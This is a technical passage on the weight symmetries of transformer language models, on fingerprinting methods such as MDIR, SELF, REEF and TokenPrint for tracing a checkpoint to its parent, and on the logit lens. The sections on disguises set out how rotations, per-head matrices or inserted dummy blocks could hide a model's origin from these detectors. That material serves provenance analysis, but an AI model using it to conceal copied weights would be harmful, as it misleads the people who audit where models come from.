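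Nanbeige also runs its whole stack of layers twice, feeding the output of the first pass into the second. Both passes use the same weights, so the tensor shapes don't distinguish this design from an ordinary single-pass model. An analyst unaware of this could count every parameter correctly and still leave out half of the computation. Comparing the loss with one pass and with two is an easy test, but only an analyst who considers the possibility of a second pass will run it.

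After all the repairs, the model completed 3 of 10 file-handling tasks and 1 of 30 tests that required several calls to the same function. Halloran attributes the second result to a limitation of the model itself. That may well be right, but another wrong setting is hard to rule out without reference outputs from Nanbeige's developers.

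## Weight changes that leave a network's function intact

Two checkpoints with the same architecture and settings can give the same output for every text even though almost all their stored numbers differ. A function-preserving transformation is a change to the weights that leaves every output the same. Developers use these transformations to make models easier to compress, and someone could use them to hide a model's origin. They also limit what an analyst can infer from a weight matrix. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any quantity altered by such a transformation is a property of the parameterization (one particular way of writing the model down), not of the model itself.

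### Reordering and rescaling neurons

The order of the neurons in an MLP layer is arbitrary. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, replacing $W_{\text{gate}}$ with $W_{\text{gate}}P$, $W_{\text{up}}$ with $W_{\text{up}}P$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ with $P^\top W_{\text{down}}$ changes nothing:

$$\bigl(\varphi(\hat m W_{\text{gate}}P)\odot \hat m W_{\text{up}}P\bigr)P^\top W_{\text{down}} = \bigl(\varphi(\hat m W_{\text{gate}})\odot \hat m W_{\text{up}}\bigr)W_{\text{down}}$$

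The function $\varphi$ and the coordinatewise product act on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons only reorders their outputs, and this reordering cancels because $PP^\top = I$. A layer with 14,336 neurons, like Mistral's, has more than $10^{53{,}000}$ equivalent orders.

A gated MLP also allows rescaling of its linear branch. If $C$ is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal,

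$$W_{\text{up}} \to W_{\text{up}}C, \qquad W_{\text{down}} \to C^{-1}W_{\text{down}}$$

makes each neuron's output $c$ times larger and its output weights $c$ times smaller. A negative $c$ reverses both signs. The gate matrix has no such freedom, because SiLU does not scale with its input. SiLU(2) is 1.76, while twice SiLU(1) is 1.46. Other activation functions have their own rules. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list positive rescaling for ReLU and sign flips for tanh in ordinary, ungated layers.

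Neurons cannot be mixed in this way, because the activation function acts on each one separately and rotating them before it would change the result. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) rotates MLP activations to make them easier to store at low precision. The inverse rotation can be merged into $W_{\text{down}}$, but the rotation itself remains as an extra multiplication whenever the model runs.

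### Exchanging heads and changing their coordinates

An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so their order does not matter. When a head is moved, its query, key and value matrices must move together with its block of the output matrix, as Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) note in *Interfaces and Modules*. Grouped-query attention allows fewer orders, because query heads can trade places only within a group that shares a key and value, or as whole groups. With 32 query heads in eight groups of four, there are about $4 \times 10^{15}$ allowed orders, compared with $3 \times 10^{35}$ if every head had its own key and value.

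The coordinates inside a head are also partly arbitrary. Without RoPE, any invertible matrix $S$ can go into the query–key product with its inverse, and any invertible $T$ into the value–output product:

$$(W_Q S)(W_K S^{-\top})^\top = W_Q S S^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top, \qquad (W_V T)(T^{-1}W_O) = W_V W_O$$

Attention averages value vectors across tokens without mixing their coordinates, so $T$ passes through the averaging and cancels in the output matrix.

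For a small example, let the width and the head size both be 2:

$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_QW_K^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Inserting $S$ gives two different matrices with the same product:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_QS=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_KS^{-\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

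The product's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along its main directions, are 3.30 and 0.30 both before and after the change. The Frobenius norm of the query matrix rises from 2.45 to 4.69, while the key matrix's norm falls from 1.73 to 1. The two rows of $W_K$ are the keys of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine of the angle between them falls from 0.71 to 0, so the keys of the same two inputs look similar in one checkpoint and unrelated in an equivalent one.

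If the query and key layers have biases, these must be transformed by the same matrices as the weights. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, also shows that without RoPE the key bias has no effect, because it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores and the softmax cancels it. With RoPE the key bias matters, because its contribution varies with the distance between tokens. A value bias is redundant if the layer has an output bias. The attention weights sum to one, so each head's value bias adds the same vector, $b_V W_O$, to every token's output, and the output bias can absorb it.

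### What RoPE still allows

RoPE puts a rotation $R_n$, which depends on the distance $n$ between two tokens, in the middle of the query–key product. After the insertion of $S$, the product becomes

$$W_Q\,S R_n S^{-1}\,W_K^\top$$

This equals the original at every distance if $S R_n = R_n S$. The pairs turn at different speeds, so $S$ cannot mix them. Within one pair, the matrices that commute with every rotation have the form

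$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\-b&a\end{pmatrix}$$

which is itself a rotation combined with a scale. Each pair therefore has two free numbers. A head with 128 rotary coordinates has 128 free numbers in its query–key product, where it would have $128^2 = 16{,}384$ without RoPE.

In the example, suppose that two tokens are a quarter turn apart. The matrix $S$ from before now changes the product, while $S' = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$, a turn of 45 degrees with a scale of $\sqrt2$, does not:

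$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-2&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{original}}\qquad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{with }S}\qquad\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-2&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{with }S'}$$

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) proves that two attention layers with RoPE that compute the same function normally differ only in the order of their heads, a rotation and scale for each rotary pair, and an invertible matrix for each value–output product. The proof assumes that every matrix has full rank and that no two heads attend identically. If two heads did attend identically, only the sum of their value–output products would affect the output, so content could move freely between them.

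Several common designs change the count of free numbers. Phi-1 rotates only half of each head's 64 coordinates, so any invertible matrix can still mix the 32 unrotated ones. In models that normalize queries and keys, multiplying a head's whole query matrix by a positive constant has no effect except through $\varepsilon$, but scales that differ between pairs must go into the query and key gains. With grouped-query attention, all heads that share a key must also share $S$. Morrow calculates that grouping alone reduces the free numbers in the query–key products of one Llama 2 70B layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072. RoPE reduces them further to 1,024. The value–output products still have 131,072 because RoPE does not apply to them.

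### Merging gains and rotating the residual stream

A matrix that directly follows a normalization can absorb its gain:

$$N(x;g)\,W = N(x;1)\,\operatorname{diag}(g)\,W$$

The gain before attention must be folded into the query, key and value matrices, and the gain before the MLP into the gate and up matrices. In a mixture of experts, the MLP gain must be folded into the router and every expert. The final gain can be folded into the unembedding, but a model with tied embeddings needs a separate copy of the matrix for this, since the embedding must stay unchanged.

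Merging the gains makes a much larger change possible. If $R$ is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths), RMSNorm without a gain gives $N(xR) = N(x)R$. The whole residual stream can then rotate:

$$E \to ER,\qquad W_{\text{read}} \to R^\top W_{\text{read}},\qquad W_{\text{write}} \to W_{\text{write}}R,\qquad U \to UR$$

Here $E$ and $U$ are the embedding and unembedding, with one row per token, $W_{\text{read}}$ is any matrix that takes its input from the stream, and $W_{\text{write}}$ is any matrix whose output the code adds to it. Every head and neuron still receives the same input as before. Van Nierop (2024) points out in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* that all layers must use the same $R$, because each residual addition combines the old stream with a new output.

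LayerNorm allows fewer rotations because it subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Van Nierop shows that $R$ has to leave this direction fixed. Tran and colleagues note that a general rotation requires rewriting the LayerNorm model first. In a Pre-LN model, subtracting the mean from each embedding row and from everything the layers write to the stream does this without changing the output, since LayerNorm removes those means anyway. The stream then always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result, and any rotation works as long as the code uses RMSNorm.

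If the gains stay in place, the coordinates can in general only be reordered along with their gains and, under RMSNorm, flipped in sign. This limit always applies to models with output normalization, such as Grok-2, because no matrix can absorb their output gains. A rotation preserves their function only if it doesn't mix coordinates with different gains. The same limit applies to post-LN models.

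Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding shifts all the logits at a position equally, so the probabilities stay the same. If the model caps its logits, as Grok-2 does, the probabilities can change because the cap makes the shifts unequal.

All of these equalities assume exact arithmetic, so two checkpoints that are equivalent at full precision can behave differently after compression. Bento and Seabra gave two copies of Llama 2 7B the same further training and learned rotations for one of them. At 16-bit precision, both had a perplexity of 4.08 on a 2,048-token text. After rounding to four-bit weights, the rotated copy had a perplexity of 5.45 and the other had 13.22.

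### The symmetry group and its size

The function-preserving changes of a network form a group, since one can undo each of them and combine any two. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, derive the full group for standard multi-head attention. With $H$ heads of size $d_h$, it is

$$\bigl(GL(d_h)^H \times GL(d_h)^H\bigr) \rtimes S_H$$

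$GL(d_h)$ is the set of invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrices, and $S_H$ is the set of head orders. There is one copy of $GL(d_h)$ for each query–key product and one for each value–output product. RoPE restricts each query–key copy to rotations and scalings of the rotary pairs. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) likewise concludes that, in attention without RoPE, a head is characterized by its two products.

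Wang and Wang count more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. Twelve layers of twelve heads of size 64 would give $12 \times 12 \times 2 \times 64^2 = 1{,}179{,}648$. That is about 1% of the model, but enough to change every entry of every attention matrix. They also tested pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and transformations outside it caused large errors. The tests support the formula for standard attention, but the claim that the group is complete depends on the proof, since no experiment can try every possible change. GPT-2 does not use RoPE, so these tests do not cover the smaller group.

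The count covers attention only. Van Nierop adds the shared rotation of the residual stream, which brings the total for the smallest GPT-2 to 1,473,409. Van Nierop also gives a total of 201 million for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, but the formula assumes LayerNorm and no RoPE, while LLaMA uses RMSNorm and RoPE. Adjusting for these differences gives about 118 million, or 0.2% of the model's parameters.

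### Changes that add or remove parts

A function-preserving change can also alter tensor shapes. The simplest method is to add a part and set its output weights to zero. Such a part fails the full-rank condition in the proofs, so its other weights can take any values.

| Change | Effect on the function |
|---|---|
| Add a neuron or head with zero output weights | exact |
| Split a neuron into two copies whose output weights add up to the original's | exact |
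| Add a block with zero output matrices | exact in Pre-LN and Peri-LN, usually not in Post-LN |
| Duplicate every residual coordinate and halve the matrices that read the stream | exact |
| Remove a ReLU neuron that cannot fire | exact |
| Remove a neuron that did not fire on a sample of texts | approximate |
| Duplicate a trained layer | approximate |
| Swap two neighbouring layers | approximate |
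| Train a smaller network to imitate the model | approximate |

Adding a block to a Post-LN network can change its function even when the block's layers add nothing, because the block still normalizes the stream again. Padding existing heads with zeros from 64 to 128 coordinates changes the usual divisor of the attention scores from 8 to 11.3, so the query matrix has to be multiplied by $\sqrt2$ to compensate. In a RoPE model, the padding may also change the rotation speeds, which usually depend on the head size.

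The weights are sometimes enough to prove that a ReLU neuron never fires, in which case removing it leaves the function intact. A $d$-dimensional input normalized by RMSNorm without a gain has a length of at most $\sqrt d$, so a neuron with input weights $w$ and a bias below $-\sqrt d\,\lVert w\rVert$ always outputs zero. If the neuron was only observed to be silent on a sample, removing it is what Zhao and colleagues call a data-dependent symmetry, which may not hold on other texts. SiLU and GELU neurons rarely output exactly zero, so removing one with nonzero output weights usually preserves the function only approximately.

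Duplicating a trained layer $F$ is inexact even if both copies have half the original output. The two copies together give

$$x + \tfrac12F(x) + \tfrac12F\bigl(x+\tfrac12F(x)\bigr) \approx x + F(x) + \tfrac14F'(x)[F(x)]$$

The last term is a quarter of the layer's response to its own output, so it is small if the layer responds weakly to that output. Reducing a network's size usually takes further training. *CrossGMN* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) describes a method that uses information from a trained network to refine the initial weights of a smaller one. The refined weights are only a starting point for training the smaller network to match the larger one's outputs.

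### What survives each change

| Change | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder neurons | the neurons' activations and weights, as a set | neuron numbers |
| Rescale the linear branch | gate values, each neuron's contribution to the stream | size and sign of activations, norms of the up and down matrices |
| Exchange heads | attention patterns and products, as a set | head numbers |
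| Insert $S$ (no RoPE) | attention patterns, query–key product and its singular values | norms of the separate query and key matrices, angles between keys |
| Insert $S$ (RoPE) | the same, plus the angle between query and key in each pair | lengths of queries and keys in each pair |
| Insert $T$ | value–output product and its singular values, the head's output | value vectors, norms of the value and output matrices |
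| Rotate the residual stream | attention patterns, neuron activations, singular values of both products, angles between residual vectors | single residual coordinates, entries of both products |
| Merge gains | attention patterns, neuron activations, the residual stream | stored gains, singular values of products of the stored matrices |

The last row is easy to overlook. The singular values of the products are among the most robust quantities in a checkpoint, but an analyst comparing two files should merge the gains in both before calculating these values.

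Several tests described earlier depend on these rules. Reordering neurons or rotating the stream doesn't change Park's score for pairing the two halves of an MLP, because neither changes the trace or the Frobenius norm of the product. Saponati and colleagues use two scores to tell decoders from encoders. A rotation leaves the symmetry score unchanged, but it can change the directionality score, which compares rows with columns, because it mixes the columns with each other. RoPE's frequency bands are safest to measure as the product of query and key lengths in each pair, because someone could flatten a band in the keys alone by shrinking those coordinates and enlarging the matching ones in the queries. A ranking of neurons by activation size is even easier to change, by rescaling the linear branch.

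Features that are arbitrary in principle can still carry information about an unaltered model, because ordinary training does not choose coordinates at random. Morrow proves that under idealized gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, the matrix $W_Q^\top W_Q - W_K^\top W_K$ never changes in a model without RoPE. In a small model trained on Shakespeare, plain gradient descent kept the size of this difference nearly constant. AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, did not, and some heads ended up with larger query weights and others with larger key weights. Morrow then repeated the AdamW run, rebalancing the two matrices every 200 steps without changing their product, and the loss was no worse. In that model, the imbalance between a head's query and key matrices came from the optimizer and had no bearing on what the head did.

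## Matching a disguised checkpoint to a known model

If an undocumented checkpoint descends from a published model, much of the reconstruction may be unnecessary. A fine-tuned copy usually keeps its parent's architecture, tokenizer and settings, and much of what researchers know about the parent's heads and neurons probably still applies. But comparing the two files entry by entry can miss even a functionally identical copy, because someone may have rotated the residual stream or reordered the neurons.

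### Finding the rotation between two embedding matrices

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, describe a method called MDIR that needs only the weights. It starts with the embeddings:

1. Find the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and collect their rows from the two embedding matrices as $E$ and $E'$.
2. Find the rotation or reflection $\tilde U$ that brings $E$ closest to $E'$. Polar decomposition splits the matrix $E^\top E'$ into a rotation and a stretch, and MDIR keeps the rotation.
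3. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the permutation $P$ closest to $\tilde U$, which is the one with the largest trace $c = \operatorname{Tr}(P\tilde U^\top)$.
4. Calculate how likely two unrelated models would be to reach a trace this large.
5. If the match is significant, repeat the comparison on the attention and MLP matrices.

For a small example, take a width of 2 and three shared tokens. Suppose someone swapped the two coordinates and then trained the model a little further:

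$$E=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad E'=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&2\\1&1.1\\3&-0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad E^\top E'=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&5.1\\10&0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad \tilde U\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.03&1.00\\1.00&-0.03\end{pmatrix}$$

The closest permutation is the swap, and its trace is 1.999 out of a possible 2.

Step 4 uses the bound

$$p \le d!\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{c^2}{2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the width. If the models are unrelated, $\tilde U$ should be a random rotation, and the chance that its trace with one fixed permutation reaches $c$ is about $\exp(-c^2/2)$. The factor $d!$ corrects for having picked the best of $d!$ permutations. This correction matters a great deal. With a fixed permutation, the trace would typically be around 1 in size, but at a width of 4,096 the best permutation should reach more than 200 by luck alone.

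At that width, $\ln(4{,}096!)$ is about 29,979, so the bound falls below 1 once $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{2 \times 29{,}979} \approx 245$, which is about 6% of the largest possible trace, 4,096. At a trace of 250, the bound is already about $10^{-552}$. Zhang and Goldstein give 40% of the maximum as an example for related models, and at that trace the bound is roughly $10^{-570{,}000}$.

These exponents should not be taken literally, because the formula leaves out a constant and the proof that $\tilde U$ is random assumes that one of the embedding matrices consists of independent Gaussian numbers, which is not true of trained embeddings. An experiment is therefore an important check. Zhang and Goldstein trained four models with 291 million parameters, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched, while models with different seeds did not, even when they had the same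 training data.

MDIR also works when the two models have different tokenizers. Zhang and Goldstein replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B with zeros, switched to the GPT-NeoX tokenizer and trained the model on 12 billion tokens. The model's width is 896, so the trace must exceed about 102.

| Training tokens | Trace | Bound on $p$ | Coordinates matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | not significant | 110 |
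| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | $10^{-4{,}750}$ | 828 |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | $10^{-11{,}813}$ | 896 |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | $10^{-20{,}806}$ | 896 |

The first row shows how cautious the bound is. A random permutation leaves about one coordinate in its original place, so even 110 correct matches out of 896 are overwhelming evidence. An analyst who suspects an undisguised copy should count these matches as well as calculate the trace.

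Adding noise to the embeddings is a poor way to disguise a checkpoint. When the noise was three times as large as the embedding values, the trace for Llama-3.2-3B fell only from 3,072 to 2,860, while the model's perplexity rose from 4 to about $5 \times 10^{12}$.

A match can also show which original layer each layer came from. MDIR traced the layers of SOLAR-10.7B to the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24, which agrees with SOLAR's technical report. It also matched the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B to layers 0–5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 23, 26 and 29–31 of Llama-3.1-8B. Someone applying research on the larger model to the smaller one would need this map, because layer 6 of the smaller model corresponds to layer 8 of the larger one.

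### Scores on LeaFBench

LeaFBench is a common test for methods that identify a model's origin. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), it contains 149 model instances built from seven base models by fine-tuning, merging, distillation and other changes. Some differ only in their system prompts or in the documents they can look up, so their weights are unchanged. This is probably why *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) tested its weight-based method on only 65 instances.

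The table gives the results of both evaluations. AUC is the probability that a random related pair scores as more similar than a random unrelated pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column is the share of related pairs that a method finds when it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones.

| Evaluation | Method | What it compares | Accuracy | AUC | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDIR | MDIR | rotations between weight matrices | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |
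| MDIR | PDF | distributions of weight values | 99.6% | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| MDIR | HuRef | products of weights and token embeddings | 99.2% | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| MDIR | REEF | activations | 89.2% | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| SELF | SELF | singular values and eigenvalues | 99.6% | 0.986 | 97.9% |
| SELF | HuRef | products of weights and token embeddings | 98.3% | 0.987 | 88.8% |
| SELF | REEF | activations | 89.4% | 0.878 | 62.7% |

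MDIR gets the same perfect score with any cutoff for $p$ between 0.001 and $10^{-125{,}105}$, so the result doesn't depend on a carefully chosen threshold. However, Zhang and Goldstein note that none of the models in LeaFBench has rotated or permuted attention coordinates, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a method can recognize an ordinary derivative after further training, rather than a disguised one.

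### Quantities that a disguise leaves unchanged

SELF compares numbers that rotations and permutations do not change, so it does not need to search for a rotation. For each of the first eight layers, it takes the 256 largest singular values of $W_QW_K^\top$ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$. It scales each list to unit length, and the distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their scaled lists. SELF classifies two models as related if their distance is below 24.

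Zhang and colleagues tested the method on disguised copies of OPT-1.3B. After they permuted the residual stream, the query weights differed from the originals by a total of about 2.7 million, but the SELF distance was only 0.0049. After they inserted random invertible matrices into the query–key products of all eight layers, the distance was 0.0259. RoPE would have allowed far fewer such insertions, but OPT does not use it.

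Heavy retraining is harder for SELF to handle than disguise. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was at a distance of 21.0 from its parent, and a pruned Llama 2 with 1.3 billion parameters was 23.3 from the original, just inside the threshold of 24. The closest unrelated pair, Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B, was 34.5 apart. Zhang and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on LeaFBench itself, which slightly inflates SELF's accuracy but doesn't affect its AUC.

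HuRef's result depends on which tokens the analyst chooses, a weakness that SELF was designed to avoid. Zhang and colleagues searched for tokens that would make Qwen1.5-7B look like Llama 2 7B. After 100 rounds, they had raised the similarity from 28% to 95% without changing either model. An accuser could select such tokens on purpose, though an analyst is unlikely to choose them by accident.

### Comparing activations and predictions

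REEF runs the same texts through both models and uses a measure called CKA to check whether texts that are close together in one model's activations are also close together in the other's. Rotating the activations doesn't change CKA, but CKA can be high for models that have nothing in common. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors, each with 8,192 coordinates. With so few vectors in so many dimensions, the vectors in each set are nearly at right angles to one another, so the two patterns of distances look alike. A corrected formula reduced the score to 0.001.

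The correction only partly solves the problem. Seven unrelated language models still had corrected scores between 0.61 and 0.80, compared with an average of 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights. Training on similar text seems to make models organize it in similar ways. In a larger test by Tang and colleagues, REEF classified every unrelated pair as related at its usual threshold of 0.5. Its ranking of candidates is still useful, with an AUC of about 0.9 on LeaFBench, but its absolute scores are misleading.

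Tang and colleagues propose TrFP, a method that measures how strongly each layer changes the residual vector for each text. The measurements use only vector lengths, so rotating the residual stream doesn't change them. In their test of 770 model pairs, a single threshold separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones.

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares two models by finding, in each, 64 groups of residual coordinates that rise and fall together as the model processes a text. It averages each group's activity at every token, then correlates every group in one model with every group in the other. The score is the highest of these 4,096 correlations, each averaged over ten texts.

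| Comparison | FNF score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat and a permuted copy | 0.999 |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0.949 |
| Llama 2 7B chat and Llemma, trained on 700 billion more tokens | 0.833 |
| Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B | 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, both instruction-tuned | 0.465 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B | 0.377 |
| Llama 2 7B chat and OpenLLaMA, same architecture but trained separately | 0.206 |

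The middle of this table is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe correlations above 0.5 as strong, but SOLAR's is only slightly above that even though it contains Mistral's weights. The two Qwen models come from the same developer but may not share weights. FNF's published tests cover disguise by permutation and scaling. A general rotation might be harder for FNF to handle, because it mixes the coordinates that FNF sorts into groups.

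*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models by their predictions. It gave 250 short prompts to 32 models, converted a late residual vector into scores for every token, and measured how many of the top 20 tokens two models shared. A version that uses only the final output should work on any function-preserving disguise. With just the top five output tokens, the AUC for recognizing models from the same lineage was 0.87.

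Models can make similar predictions without sharing weights. Models trained separately on the same data had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases and 0.22 for unrelated models. GPT-NeoX-20B and RWKV-4 were trained on the same text collection as the Pythia models, and both resembled the Pythia models about as much as those models resembled one another. But RWKV is a recurrent network, not a transformer, so an analyst who inferred its architecture from this resemblance would be wrong.

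TokenPrint is therefore better for shortlisting candidates. It ranked the true base among the top two of 33 candidates for all five models tested that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on its R1 model's outputs, but ranked it first for only one. Comparing weights could then test the most likely candidates.

Weight comparisons, by contrast, can miss a model that contributed only its outputs. FuseLLM-7B started from the weights of Llama 2 7B and also learned from the output probabilities of OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. Its SELF distance was 0.44 from Llama 2, 56.5 from OpenLLaMA and 44.6 from MPT-7B. This result correctly identifies Llama 2 as the match for someone reconstructing the architecture, but it would miss two of the three sources for someone investigating whether a developer copied another model's abilities.

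### Disguises that may escape detection

Zhang and Goldstein warn that MDIR may miss some combinations of changes. A general rotation of the residual stream is enough to make the first test miss a match. MDIR would still estimate the rotation in step 2, but no permutation would be close to it, so the trace would stay low. The quality of the fit would be a better clue. At a width of 4,096, a rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters, while 30,000 shared tokens have 123 million embedding values, so a rotation that fits nearly all of those values is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

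Zhang and Goldstein's remedy is to undo the estimated rotation and then compare the attention and MLP matrices. Someone could also disguise each head's value matrix with a different invertible matrix, and Zhang and Goldstein leave the general version of that problem to future work. The gate matrices are then probably the best ones to compare, because a disguise can only reorder their neurons. Once the analyst has merged the normalization gains in both files and undone the rotation, each neuron's gate weights in one model should closely match those of a neuron in the other.

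SELF has a different weakness: it always reads the first eight layers. Someone could insert eight blocks with random query and key weights and zero output matrices at the start of a Pre-LN model, and SELF would then compare the wrong layers. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other, as MDIR does, would solve this.

All of these methods can miss a small contribution. The model dot-v2.7 contains some of TinyLlama's weights, but in such a small proportion that SELF, HuRef and REEF all failed to detect them.

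### What counts as related

Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they started from the same random weights, even if all their training was separate. Rotating the whole residual stream would not reduce the loss, so ordinary training leaves the coordinates roughly as the random seed set them. This definition makes sense for tracing weights, but it can mislead anyone who wants to reuse knowledge about components, because two models with the same seed and different training data could have matching coordinates and still use a particular head for different purposes.

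A match also doesn't show which model was copied from the other. Both may descend from a third, and MDIR cannot yet determine which of three related models are closest. Release dates and development records are usually better evidence of the direction of copying.

Some disputes about a model's origin end with an admission. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the developers of Llama3-V withdrew their model in 2024 after acknowledging that they had derived it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without credit. Part of the evidence was that both models could read rare inscriptions on ancient oracle bones, a skill that an independent developer would be unlikely to have trained by chance. In the same year, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b, and Mistral AI's chief executive confirmed that it was a leaked internal model.

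*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which introduced the PDF method, found that the weight distributions of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE closely resembled those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" the Qwen model, meaning that it had turned an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and continued to train it. In July 2025, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model.

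The resemblance is a good reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence than *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* suggests. The paper calls such a match between independent models extremely unlikely. To show how much independent models normally differ, it compares Qwen2.5-14B with Qwen2-57B-A14B. But according to Zhang and Goldstein, Qwen2-57B-A14B was upcycled from a 7-billion-parameter model, so the comparison is poor evidence of how similar two independent models of the same size would be. The paper also argues that Qwen's fingerprint survived Pangu's training on 13 trillion tokens, but a developer could just as well train a model from scratch on that much text.

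Comparing individual weights would be more decisive than comparing their distributions. Pangu's different tokenizer need not prevent this, since MDIR recognized Qwen2.5-0.5B after a change of tokenizer. In a further comparison of 25 models, Zhang and Goldstein listed Pangu as a model "of unclear origin". A highly significant trace between the two embedding matrices would be strong evidence of shared weights. A low trace would support Huawei's account without proving it, because a rotation could also produce a low trace.

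## Reading intermediate predictions with the logit lens and tuned lens

An analyst who can't match a checkpoint to a published model has to study its parts directly, and the logit lens is an easy place to start. It applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network. This scores every token as if the remaining layers (whole blocks) did not exist. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that GPT-2's intermediate predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one.

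### The formula and a worked example

Let $x_\ell$ be the residual vector of one token after $\ell$ of the model's $L$ layers, and let $F_k$ be the vector that layer $k$ adds. The last residual vector is then

$$x_L = x_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k$$

The model calculates its scores as $N(x_L; g)\,U^\top$, where $g$ is the final gain and $U$ is the unembedding, with one row per token. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

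$$\text{LogitLens}(x_\ell) = N(x_\ell; g)\,U^\top$$

The analyst runs the model on a text, saves the residual vector after every layer, applies the formula to each one and lists the highest-scoring tokens. These steps require no training.

In this example with invented numbers, a model of width 2 has read "The capital of France is" and can predict only three tokens. Their unembedding rows are (0, 4) for " the", (4, 0) for " Paris" and (2, 1) for " Rome". The final normalization is RMSNorm with a gain of one.

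| Depth | Residual vector | After RMSNorm | " the" | " Paris" | " Rome" | Probability of " Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | 4.53 | 3.39 | 2.83 | 21% |
| Middle | (8, 6) | (1.13, 0.85) | 3.39 | 4.53 | 3.11 | 64% |
| Last | (24, 10) | (1.31, 0.54) | 2.18 | 5.22 | 3.15 | 85% |

The top token changes from " the" to " Paris" between the early and middle depths. The last row is the model's actual output.

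### What the logit lens assumes

The lens needs the model's final normalization, its unembedding and any later steps that affect the scores. Leaving out RMSNorm's rescaling would not change the ranking of the tokens, because the rescaling divides the whole vector by one positive number, but the last row's scores would be 40, 96 and 58 and the probabilities would be far too extreme. Leaving out the gain can change the ranking. If the model's final gain were (1, 3), " the" would score 6.53 in the last row and come first. *JLence*, a reproduction of a related lens on Qwen and Gemma models, has to handle each family's final normalization and Gemma 2's cap on scores.

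The formula treats the final vector as a plain sum, which is true of Pre-LN models but not Post-LN ones. Some recent models don't have a single residual vector. According to *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers*, DeepSeek-v4-flash carries a matrix from one sublayer to the next, so an analyst must find out how the code reduces it to a vector before the unembedding.

The assumption most likely to fail is that a direction means the same thing at every depth. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next calculation, and only the last layers have to align with the unembedding. Residual connections still make the assumption plausible, because anything that no later layer changes reaches the unembedding intact.

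A disguise that rotates the whole residual stream doesn't change the readings, because the unembedding rotates with it.

### Which reconstruction errors show up

An analyst can also use the lens to look for faults in a reconstruction. The likely effects below follow from the formula.

| Error | Likely effect on the readings |
|---|---|
| Wrong token labels on the unembedding rows | unrelated tokens at every depth, including the last |
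| Embedding used in place of a separate unembedding | implausible tokens at every depth, including the last |
| Embedding multiplier applied twice | almost the same reading at every depth |
| One faulty layer in the middle | readings improve up to that layer, then stop improving or get worse |
| Two neighbouring layers in the wrong order | little or none |
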